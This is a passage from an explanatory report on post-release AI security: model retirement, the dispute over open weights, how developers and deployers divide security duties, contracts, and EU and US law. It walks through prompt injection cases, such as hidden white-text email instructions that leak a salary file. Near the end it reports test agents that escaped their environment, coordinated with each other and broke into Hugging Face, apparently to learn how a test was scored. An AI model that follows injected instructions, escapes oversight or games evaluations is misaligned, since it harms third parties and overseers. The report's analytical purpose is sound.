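Hosted models also become outdated, but their developers can retire them. In 2025, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Once a model was retired, requests to it would fail. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its API in July, less than five months after the model's release.

A developer's decision to put new classifiers in front of an old model depends partly on cost, because the developer has to test the combination and run it for a shrinking number of customers. Customers can't tell from the model's name whether a classifier has been added, because the name identifies the weights. Claude Fable 5, for example, kept its name when Anthropic added a classifier in July. A deployer that stays on an old version should ask its supplier which safeguards still receive updates.

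Attackers also target old versions. Zhipu, for example, gave up on copying Fable and turned to an older Claude model. Retiring old versions prevents this but causes trouble for honest customers.

Suppose the shop's supplier gives 60 days' notice before withdrawing a model. The software company has to rewrite the system prompt for the replacement and repeat its security tests. If it leaves this until the last week, it may switch to a model it has barely tested. If it misses the date, the assistant stops working. A sudden withdrawal, such as that of Fable 5 in June, leaves no time for this work. A shop with downloaded weights avoids the deadline, but it can keep running a flawed model for ten years without anyone making it stop.

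### The dispute over publishing weights

Powerful companies are now arguing publicly about open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more of them, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours more caution. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to hosted models.

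*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall published weights. Anyone who has downloaded the files can keep a copy. Those who favour caution start from this fact, which neither side disputes. It is harder to settle whether models have reached the point where it matters.

GLM-5.3 is the main test case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study done for Anthropic, found that the model could build complete software attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. In tests by the security company Irregular,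 the model completed only three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu tested the model's safety before publishing the weights. Better refusal training would have discouraged casual misuse, but NIST observed about the previous version, GLM-5.2, that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

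There is less evidence of actual harm. The House chairmen point to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, but the reports don't establish whether the attacker would have failed without it. Keeping weights private doesn't prevent such attacks, since the 2025 espionage campaign relied on a hosted model. It did let Anthropic discover that campaign and ban the accounts.

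Supporters of open models argue that outsiders can inspect and repair them. Han and Takahashi's work is evidence for this, because they needed no permission from Meta or Alibaba to examine the models or build a patch. It also disproves the strongest version of the opposing claim, that safeguards can only weaken after publication, because a deployer can strengthen its own copy. But a patch protects people only if deployers apply it. Attackers will not, and thousands of deployers have not even protected their servers with a password.

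Open models also protect customers from the decisions of one company or government. In June, a firm that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight, while a firm with downloaded weights could have kept using its model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 one day after the US order. The protection covers only the copy a company already has, and the company might not get the next model. The House chairmen report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

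Other benefits are well established in ordinary use. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed privacy, wider participation in research and a market less concentrated in a few large developers. Some laws exempt open models from certain duties partly because of such benefits. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, but that is a prediction about politics, which is harder to test than a claim about privacy.

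Much of the disagreement therefore concerns timing. The chairmen say that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks about five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. They treat this as proof that the comfortable six-month American lead has gone, although five months is within the four to eight months that the UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025. Even a short lead can be useful. Participants in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software by the time GLM-5.3 appeared. Attackers with the downloaded model can't use flaws that companies have repaired, but finding a flaw is quicker than getting every customer to install the fix.

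Governments could still slow the spread of a dangerous model after publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a US ban could cover Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, making such a model unattractive to ordinary businesses. This is plausible for large models, which need expensive computers that few people own. A ban would work much less well for a small model that runs on a laptop, and companies outside US jurisdiction could still host models of either size.

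## How should security work be divided between developer and deployer?

A shop that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has to do nearly all the security work itself. If it rents an assistant, it shares the work with the model's developer, a cloud host and a software company, and they all have to agree on who does what. Cloud computing companies faced this problem years earlier, and many proposals for AI start from their solution.

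### The cloud model

Suppose the furniture shop moves its website from a computer in the back office to a cloud company's data centre. Before the move, the shop handled all of its own security, from the lock on the office door to the customers' passwords. Now the cloud company secures the building, the machines and the software that keeps customers' files separate, while the shop secures whatever it puts there. The cloud company is responsible if a burglar steals a disk, but the shop is responsible if it lets anyone open its customer list without a password, even though the list is stored on the cloud company's disk.

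This is the shared-responsibility model. The dividing line depends on what the customer rents, as Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains. Each type of cloud service has a rough equivalent in AI:

| What the customer rents | What the host secures | What the customer secures | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare computers | Buildings and hardware | Operating system, applications and data | Running an open-weight model on rented machines |
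| A platform for building software | The operating system as well | Applications and data | Building a product on a hosted model |
| A finished application | The application as well | Its data, its staff accounts and how staff use the product | Renting a finished assistant |

The arrangement works because neither side has to understand the other's part of the system. The shop can use the disks without knowing how they work. The host doesn't need to read the shop's files, because a database releases a record to anyone with the right password, whatever the record contains.

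### What carries over to AI

Microsoft applies the same idea to AI in three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. Much of the existing division of work carries over to AI. For example, the host still locks the data centre, and the shop still decides which employees have accounts.

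The division of security work used for ordinary cloud services doesn't fit a model's behaviour. A customer's files don't change how the host's machines behave, but the text a customer sends to a model changes what the model does. Suppose a stranger writes a review containing instructions that make a shop's AI assistant pay a false refund. The developer trained the model to follow instructions, a software company connected it to the refund tool, and the shop set the spending limit. A different choice by any of them might have prevented the payment. But the shop can't change the model's weights, and the developer doesn't know what the shop counts as a proper refund.

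Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, because these leave them the least to secure. The advice is sensible, though Microsoft also has a commercial interest in giving it. Customers who followed it before 2025 had a product with the EchoLeak flaw, which they could not easily have found and could not have repaired themselves, but Microsoft fixed it without their having to do anything. Even with Copilot, Microsoft leaves customers to manage how they use the service and to secure their data.

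Suppliers sometimes accept responsibility for little more than the model itself. *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an article in Security Boulevard, says that the writer's company reported flaws in several AI tools and the vendors almost always replied that the flaws were not their problem. They accepted responsibility for the model but not for prompt injection, browser security or users' mistakes. The article names no vendors and gives no count, and its writer works in the security business. But some of the disclosure policies that Piao and colleagues collected exclude reports of prompt injection, which is consistent with the complaint.

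### Who does what in official guidance

The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies is mostly for deployers. Among other things, the agencies want a deployer to:

- require the developer's threat model and plan its own defences from it;
- consider its security needs when it draws up the contract;
- make the person in charge of its general cybersecurity responsible for the AI system too;
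- inspect a model in an isolated area before running it on the company network;
- log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors;
- run a full evaluation before switching to a new version;
- keep a way to cut off all incoming connections in an emergency.

A bank could do all of this, and the agencies aimed their advice especially at high-threat, high-value settings like a bank's. A furniture shop that asked a large developer for its threat model might not get a reply. The agencies also tell deployers to prefer products whose developers take an active interest in security after the sale. That is the only advice on this subject that a small shop could follow just by choosing a supplier.

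The British code and the ETSI standard based on it cover both sides. They assign duties by role:

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer | Test before release, record where public training data came from, limit how fast customers can query the model, and supply security updates where possible |
| System operator | Test before use, keep logs, pass updates on to users and tell users before the model changes |
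| Data custodian, who controls access to the data | Check that the use of the system suits the sensitivity of its data |
| End-user | Protect sensitive data from unauthorised access |

Eleven of the 13 principles apply mainly to both developers and system operators. Only one, on documentation, applies mainly to developers alone. Sharing responsibility makes sense where both can help, but it can also leave gaps. For instance, both must make sure an AI system has only the permissions it needs. If a shop's assistant has too many, the software company can blame the shop for switching them on, and the shop can blame the software company for offering them.

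One of the most useful duties is to warn others about threats that the developer can't resolve, such as prompt injection. The developer must warn system operators, who must then warn their users. The warning should describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. This doesn't make the model safer, but operators no longer have to guess which risks the developer has left to them.

The UK government thinks the code is unlikely to cover firms that sell models or components but don't develop or deploy them. An online marketplace that resells other companies' models could therefore fall outside the code, even though it may be the only company the shop deals with. Other British codes on software and company governance would probably still apply to it.

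### An industry matrix

In May 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a more detailed division in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*. The framework splits an AI system into five layers: business use, information, the application, the platform and the model. Each component is supposed to have exactly one accountable party, who answers for the result even if others do some of the work.

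CoSAI tries this out on a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection:

- The model's developer answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform answers for keeping customers' systems separate, so that the damage can't spread.
- The application's builder answers for filters, and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
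- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a plan for incidents.

This is a good checklist for an investigator, who can check which of these measures failed and who has to repair it. It is less useful for deciding who pays, because four parties are accountable for one leak, each for its own part, and the matrix does not weight the parts. CoSAI leaves liability to laws and contracts.

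The rule of one accountable party also does not hold for retrieved documents, which are one of the main ways an injection gets in. When a customer builds a product on a rented platform, CoSAI marks responsibility for these documents as "shared".

The matrix mostly reflects the interests of companies that sell AI. According to Cisco, CoSAI's founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The framework's named contributors and reviewers include staff of Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and Dell. CoSAI promises suppliers faster sales and lower support costs. Some shops have too few office staff to fill the committee in its plan for customers, which has an executive sponsor and five other leads.

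The suppliers did, however, accept that a model's developer is responsible for its weakness to injection. They also assigned less accountability to users as systems become more autonomous. When a person starts every action, that person or their organisation is mainly accountable. When an agent acts within limits while someone watches, the application's builder is accountable for its behaviour. At the highest levels of autonomy, the builder shares that accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform, and the deploying organisation remains accountable for the limits it sets.

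### A leaked salary file

Suppose the shop's staff use an email assistant that a software company built on a hosted model. The assistant can read incoming mail, open files on the shop's shared drive and send replies. A stranger writes to ask about a delivery. The stranger has also added instructions below the question, in white text on a white background, to find the staff salary file and attach it to the reply. An employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's delivery questions, and it sends the stranger the file.

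Each party could have done something to prevent this. The costs below are invented:

| Party | Possible measure | Cost | What the party knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model further to resist hidden instructions | $2 million | How often injections worked in its own tests, but nothing about this shop |
| Software company | Make the assistant ask before it sends a file outside the shop | $10,000, plus a few seconds of staff time per file | That the assistant read strangers' emails, opened private files and sent replies |
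| Shop | Block the assistant from the salary folder | $50 for an hour of a manager's time | Where the file was and who should see it, but perhaps not that an email could steal it |
| Employee | Check every reply and attachment before it goes | 20 seconds each, or 20 minutes a day for 60 replies | That a customer seemed to be asking about a delivery |

The developer could also have published its test results for almost nothing, but a warning prevents a leak only if somebody acts on it.

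Microsoft's rule for dividing tasks is that responsibility follows control, which seems fair because nobody should answer for something they couldn't change. The rule clears the cloud host, whose machines worked properly, but it doesn't rank the other four parties, because each controlled something that mattered. The employee had the last chance to stop the reply, the shop controlled the folder, the software company controlled the send button and the developer controlled the weights.

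**Responsibility depends on what each party could have known.** The employee bears the least because she could not see the white text. Most of it falls on the software company, which combined access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". He wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that a dozen products had already suffered attacks of this kind by the time of EchoLeak. A company that builds an email assistant today should therefore know the risk.

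This rule rewards ignorance, because a software company that never tested for injection would know less than one that did and would therefore have less responsibility. The rule has to treat each company as knowing what a competent one would have found out. It can also shift responsibility to the shop too easily. If the developer mentions prompt injection on page 30 of a manual, the shop has technically received a warning, but its manager may have no idea that it concerns the salary folder.

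**Responsibility falls on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost**, whom economists call the cheapest cost avoider. For this one leak, that party is clearly the shop, which could have blocked the folder for $50.

But the software company may have 2,000 customers like this one. If each spends $50 on blocking folders, the total is $100,000. The software company can build its confirmation step once for $10,000. If staff at each shop confirm five files a week, at four seconds each, that takes about 17 minutes a year per shop, or about 578 hours across all the shops. At $25 an hour, that time costs about $14,400. The first-year total is roughly $24,400, a quarter of what the shops would spend on blocking folders. The confirmation step would also protect shops that never block the folder.

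The software company would need its confirmation step even with the developer's training, because training only makes an injection less likely to work and an attacker can keep sending emails. This is true even if 500 products use the model, which can make the $2 million training look cheaper still, at $4,000 per product.

The rules therefore assign responsibility differently. Under the control rule, all four parties share it. Under the knowledge rule, it falls mainly on the software company. Under the cost rule, it falls on the shop if one counts a single leak and on the software company if one counts all of them. Counting all of them seems right when dividing work in advance, because nobody knows which shop the attacker will choose. The software company is then the best party to hold the main duty in this case. CoSAI reaches a similar result by classing email assistants as managed applications,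 where the supplier does most of the technical work.

The shop would deserve much more of the blame if the software company had offered a setting to block folders and warned the shop to use it, but a manager at the shop had turned it off to save time.

### The case for putting most duties on developers

A developer's early choices determine how much security work deployers have to do. If a model follows hidden instructions in one email out of ten, every company that builds on it needs strong filters, tight permissions and staff who check its work. If the rate is one in 10,000, many low-risk products can manage with fewer safeguards. The developer makes these choices once, before thousands of deployers know which model they will buy.

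Deployers also can't find a model's flaws by inspecting it. The weights of a hosted model are secret, and even someone who can download a model can't identify its flaws by reading the weights. Testing helps, but 10,000 deployers running the same tests would waste a lot of money learning what the developer could tell them. The developer of a hosted model can also fix it for everyone at once and may notice an attack spread across many customers.

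Small customers also have little bargaining power. The NSA and its partners can tell a deployer to demand a threat model from the developer, but they can't force the developer to respond to a customer who spends $40 a month.

Too much responsibility could make developers overcautious, though. A developer that had to pay for every leak would have reason to block harmless requests, forbid useful tools or refuse small customers whose security it couldn't check. It would also pay for leaks caused by decisions it never saw, such as a manager keeping salaries in a shared folder. And the developer of an open-weight model can't fix the copies that other people run.

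### The case for putting most duties on deployers

The same model can write birthday cards for one company and move money for another. The deployer chooses the use, supplies the data and grants the permissions. It also knows things that even a careful developer cannot, such as that a file called "spring figures" contains every employee's pay.

Permissions are also the more dependable defence, because ordinary software enforces them. David C advises assuming that some tricks will work, so it makes sense to give duties to the people who decide what a successful trick can reach.

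Incentives are another reason to give the shop some of the responsibility. The shop benefits when an assistant with broad access saves its staff time. If its supplier paid for every leak, the shop would have little reason to limit that access, and the supplier would be paying for leaks caused by access the shop had chosen.

This case is weaker when deployers don't have the choices it assumes. Many products can be given access only to a whole mailbox or to none of it. A shop can't block one folder if the software company never built that setting, and it can't weigh a risk that nobody has explained. Lohn and Hoffman forecast a shift of responsibility towards users, but without matching controls and information, the main effect would be that users bear more of the losses.

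People who discuss how to divide security work between developers and deployers tend to overlook the software company between them. In the salary case, that company decided which powers to combine, knew more about the combination than anyone else and could add a safeguard for every customer. A sensible division would have the developer reduce and measure the model's weaknesses and publish the results, the software company ship safe settings and usable controls, and the deployer decide what the assistant may reach. The employee's main duty would be to report anything odd. Reading every reply is the most expensive measure in the example and probably the least reliable, because attention fades.

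One organization can also have several roles. TRENDS Group's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a hospital that uses a decision tool based on another company's model. The hospital is a deployer and an integrator, and in some respects a provider too. If the furniture shop wrote its own email assistant, it would take on the software company's duties, even if no one there knew how to carry them out.

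### What the contracts say

Developers' standard contracts give the customer much more responsibility than any of these divisions would. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build on Claude, the customer must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and where a person should review them. The customer is also responsible for all activity under its account, which appears to include activity by someone using a stolen API key.

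Anthropic provides the service "as is", with no promise that it is free of errors. Neither side can claim from the other for indirect losses, such as lost profits or lost data, and any other claim is limited to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. These limits apply even to negligence, as far as the law allows.

Suppose the email assistant ran on Claude and the software company had paid Anthropic $30,000 over the year. If the leak cost the software company $400,000, it could recover at most $30,000 under the contract, and quite possibly nothing if its losses counted as indirect.

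Anthropic does promise to defend customers against outsiders' claims, but only claims that their authorised use of the service infringes intellectual property, so a leaked salary file isn't covered. In return, customers promise to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to material that they or their users submit. The assistant submitted the stranger's email to Claude, so if one of the shop's staff sued Anthropic over the leak, Anthropic could argue that the software company had to pay for its defence. The 12-month ceiling doesn't apply to the customer's promise, but the promise wouldn't protect Anthropic to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or violation of the law.

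OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make people who use Dots responsible for the actions these agents take and the content they share on users' behalf. Users must also provide suitable oversight, monitor their accounts and take responsibility for purchases. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the new duties for Dots users to 30 September. A separate clause makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take through connected apps.

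The stated reason is control, because the user decides what access and instructions to give the agent. That is true, but it leaves out the other two principles. OpenAI developed the model, built the product and can test it against thousands of attacks, while the user may have signed up to get help with shopping. If a hostile web page makes a Dot share a private message, the user could argue that the agent was acting on the attacker's behalf, and the wording doesn't settle whether that is right.

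OpenAI's terms also differ from CoSAI's scheme, although OpenAI helped found the coalition. CoSAI's matrix gives the builder more accountability as an agent becomes more independent, while OpenAI's terms hold the user responsible however independently the agent works. The two documents have different purposes, and CoSAI notes that its framework doesn't necessarily represent the views of all its members. Still, a customer who read only the matrix would expect OpenAI to take on more responsibility than it does under its terms.

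Developers have a reasonable argument for limiting their liability. A company that charges a fraction of a cent for an answer can't know whether the customer will use it in a birthday card or a bank transfer, and unlimited liability would raise the price for both. A fixed cap at least lets the company set a price. But a cap based on fees is unrelated to the harm, since a cheap assistant can leak just as damaging a file as an expensive one.

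Large customers may be able to negotiate their contracts. Anthropic's terms allow changes that both sides sign, and CoSAI recommends that contracts spell out what happens when a party fails in its duties. A small shop has a better chance of negotiating with the software company than with the model's developer. Before signing, it could ask for a way to block access to folders, a confirmation step before files are sent out, notice before the model changes, logs it can read, and a named person to call when something goes wrong.

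## What does the law require after release, and who pays for harm?

A contract divides losses only between the companies that signed it. A customer harmed by the furniture shop's assistant never agreed to the developer's cap on damages, and a regulator doesn't have to respect that cap either.

Some laws require a company to keep a system secure, and others require it to report attacks and accidents, usually to a public authority. Liability rules determine who compensates the victim. A company can obey one kind of law and break another. For example, it may still owe damages for a leak that it reported within an hour. A regulator may also be able to fine it for poor security before anyone has attacked the system, even though no one has a claim.

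Many of the main rules are new or have yet to take effect. This was the position in the first week of December 2026:

| Law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Security, risk reduction and reporting | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Security and deployers' duties | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
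| EU AI Act, ban on certain sexual-image generators | Safeguards against misuse | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited flaws | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure design and updates | Starts on 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation | Starts on 9 December 2026, for products put on the market after that date |
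| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Security duties in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, keeps its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, policing and medical devices. Under Article 15, the provider has to ensure that such a system resists, throughout its life, outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour by exploiting a flaw. The article mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, which plausibly include prompt injection. Under Article 72, the provider also has to monitor the system after sale by collecting and analysing data on its performance for as long as people use it, partly with deployers' help.

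Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system has become dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

None of this applies to the furniture shop's delivery assistant. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it expected about 85% of AI systems to have no requirements under it, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. The Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category, so an agent that pays refunds is high-risk only if its purpose is on the list. The assistant's provider has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but the AI Act doesn't require the assistant to resist a hidden instruction in a review. The shop's main security duty comes from the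 GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires appropriate protection for customers' personal data.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed requirements even for high-risk systems. Articles 15, 25 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

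The amendments did not change the start dates of Article 72 or Article 73, which covers reports of serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed most of Article 6, which defines that category. An authority that tried to enforce either article before December 2027 would therefore struggle to show that any system was legally high-risk.

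Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the new date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which is a poor incentive for security. A routine patch would presumably not count as a significant change, but replacing the underlying model might. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on the related question of when a modification is "substantial".

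One new rule requires developers to deal with jailbreaks. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the misuse and correct any misuse that people observe or report, including ways around the safeguards. The legislators list refusal training, classifiers and abuse detection as examples.

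For open releases, the European Union asks only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. This wording allows for the fact that nobody can recall a downloaded file, but courts will have to decide what a developer should have done before publishing it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

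A company can become the provider of a high-risk system even if it trained no model. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

Suppose the shop starts using its delivery assistant to rank applicants for a warehouse job. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so from December 2027 the shop would have to meet all the legal requirements for a provider, including resistance to attack. The original provider would no longer be responsible for that system, but it would have to give the shop technical documents, a list of known weaknesses and access for testing.

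But the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A single sentence in its terms could leave the shop with a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to carry them out. A separate rule reduces this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical help. The rule exempts suppliers of free open-source tools, but not suppliers of open general-purpose models. It is unclear how the developer of such a model would sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

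The missing information is a problem for large companies too. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hiring system built on another company's model. They turned Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist. They found that the builder of the hiring system is ultimately responsible for compliance, but the model's developer holds some of the evidence the builder needs.

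According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become responsible for the result, as the provider of a new model, if the modification uses about a third of the computing that went into the original. Fine-tuning on 5,000 customer conversations would use far less.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Some models have duties of their own, whatever product they end up in. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out, the developer has to:

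- evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it;
- assess and reduce large-scale risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that being based in the United States doesn't protect a developer from enforcement, and that refusing a request for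 information is an offence in itself.

Article 55 is mainly about theft of the model and dangers on a national scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks. A prompt injection that empties one shop's refund account is too small to count as a systemic risk, and the shop's assistant isn't high-risk. Neither of the Act's two main parts therefore covers this common kind of attack.

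The law exempts open models from only some duties. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that free open-source models are exempt from documentation duties. That exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk. Its developer must then track serious incidents like any other developer, though it will depend on users, researchers and the news to learn of them.

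### Updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected devices and software sold in the EU. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix flaws and supply free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The law covers an assistant that the shop installs, along with any online service the manufacturer built to make it work, but generally not a model that people reach only through a website.

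Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Foundations that support open-source projects for business use have lighter duties and face no fines.

A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and has the paperwork to show it, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, so manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice. The 2026 amendments repeat this rule in the AI Act.

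The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require customers to install updates. Other EU laws make banks and essential services manage known flaws, but they don't usually cover a furniture shop.

### Who must report an attack, and how soon

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
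| Code of practice under Article 55 | A serious incident with one of the most capable models | Developer | Two to 15 days, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploiting a flaw, or a severe security incident | Manufacturer | A warning within 24 hours and details within 72 |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | The organisation in charge of the data | 72 hours |
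| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A safety incident | Large developer | 72 hours |

These rules overlap. If an attacker steals applicants' records through a hiring tool in 2028, the employer may have to notify the data protection authority while the manufacturer reports the exploited flaw. The tool's provider may also have to report the theft as a serious incident, since that term includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights.

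According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider also can't alter the system during its investigation in a way that might hide the cause until it has told the authorities. Security teams tend to patch at once, which could destroy the evidence. The law allows an incomplete first report, so the sensible order is to save a copy of the system, send a short notice and then install the fix.

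A deployer normally informs the provider of a serious incident, but if it can't reach the provider, the reporting duties pass to the deployer. The law firm Freshfields notes that this includes cases where the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. A hospital might therefore have to write a technical report on a system it can't inspect. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for comment that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

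### State laws in America

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and California's SB 53 is the most important state law in force. It applies to "frontier" developers, those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

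SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard of security, so a developer with a modest plan can comply more easily than one that fails to follow an ambitious plan. The threshold for reporting is high, and a leaked customer list does not meet it. A "critical safety incident" generally involves injury, death or catastrophic harm, though it also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law has no exemption for open models.

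New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline. Its penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law lets a harmed customer sue for a breach of these duties.

The Trump administration wants a single national policy instead. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so neither this order nor the president's June 2026 order on AI can by itself override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

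### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, with no criminal directing them. The Next Web reported at the time that the agents were trying to get the hidden answers to the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and said the agents instead seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack.

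On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three outside organisations, as Fortune (2026) reported. This had also happened during testing.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is central to ordinary negligence law, which applies whether or not a company has released a product. A case built only on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would be harder to win because nobody has reported an injury. The definition also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, so the two sides could argue about what OpenAI's test was designed to provoke.

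The European Commission is moving more slowly. It was already in talks with both companies in July, and they later handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

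Officially, the Commission has only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and is assessing their replies. It wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

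The EU AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exclusion, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes. On a plain reading, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model that then damaged a stranger's computers, and owe nothing under the Act.

There are several ways to argue against that reading:

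- **The model may already have been on the market.** The Next Web named OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of the two involved. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, the exemption for models before release would be hard to claim for it, though OpenAI could reply that the version under test was a different one.
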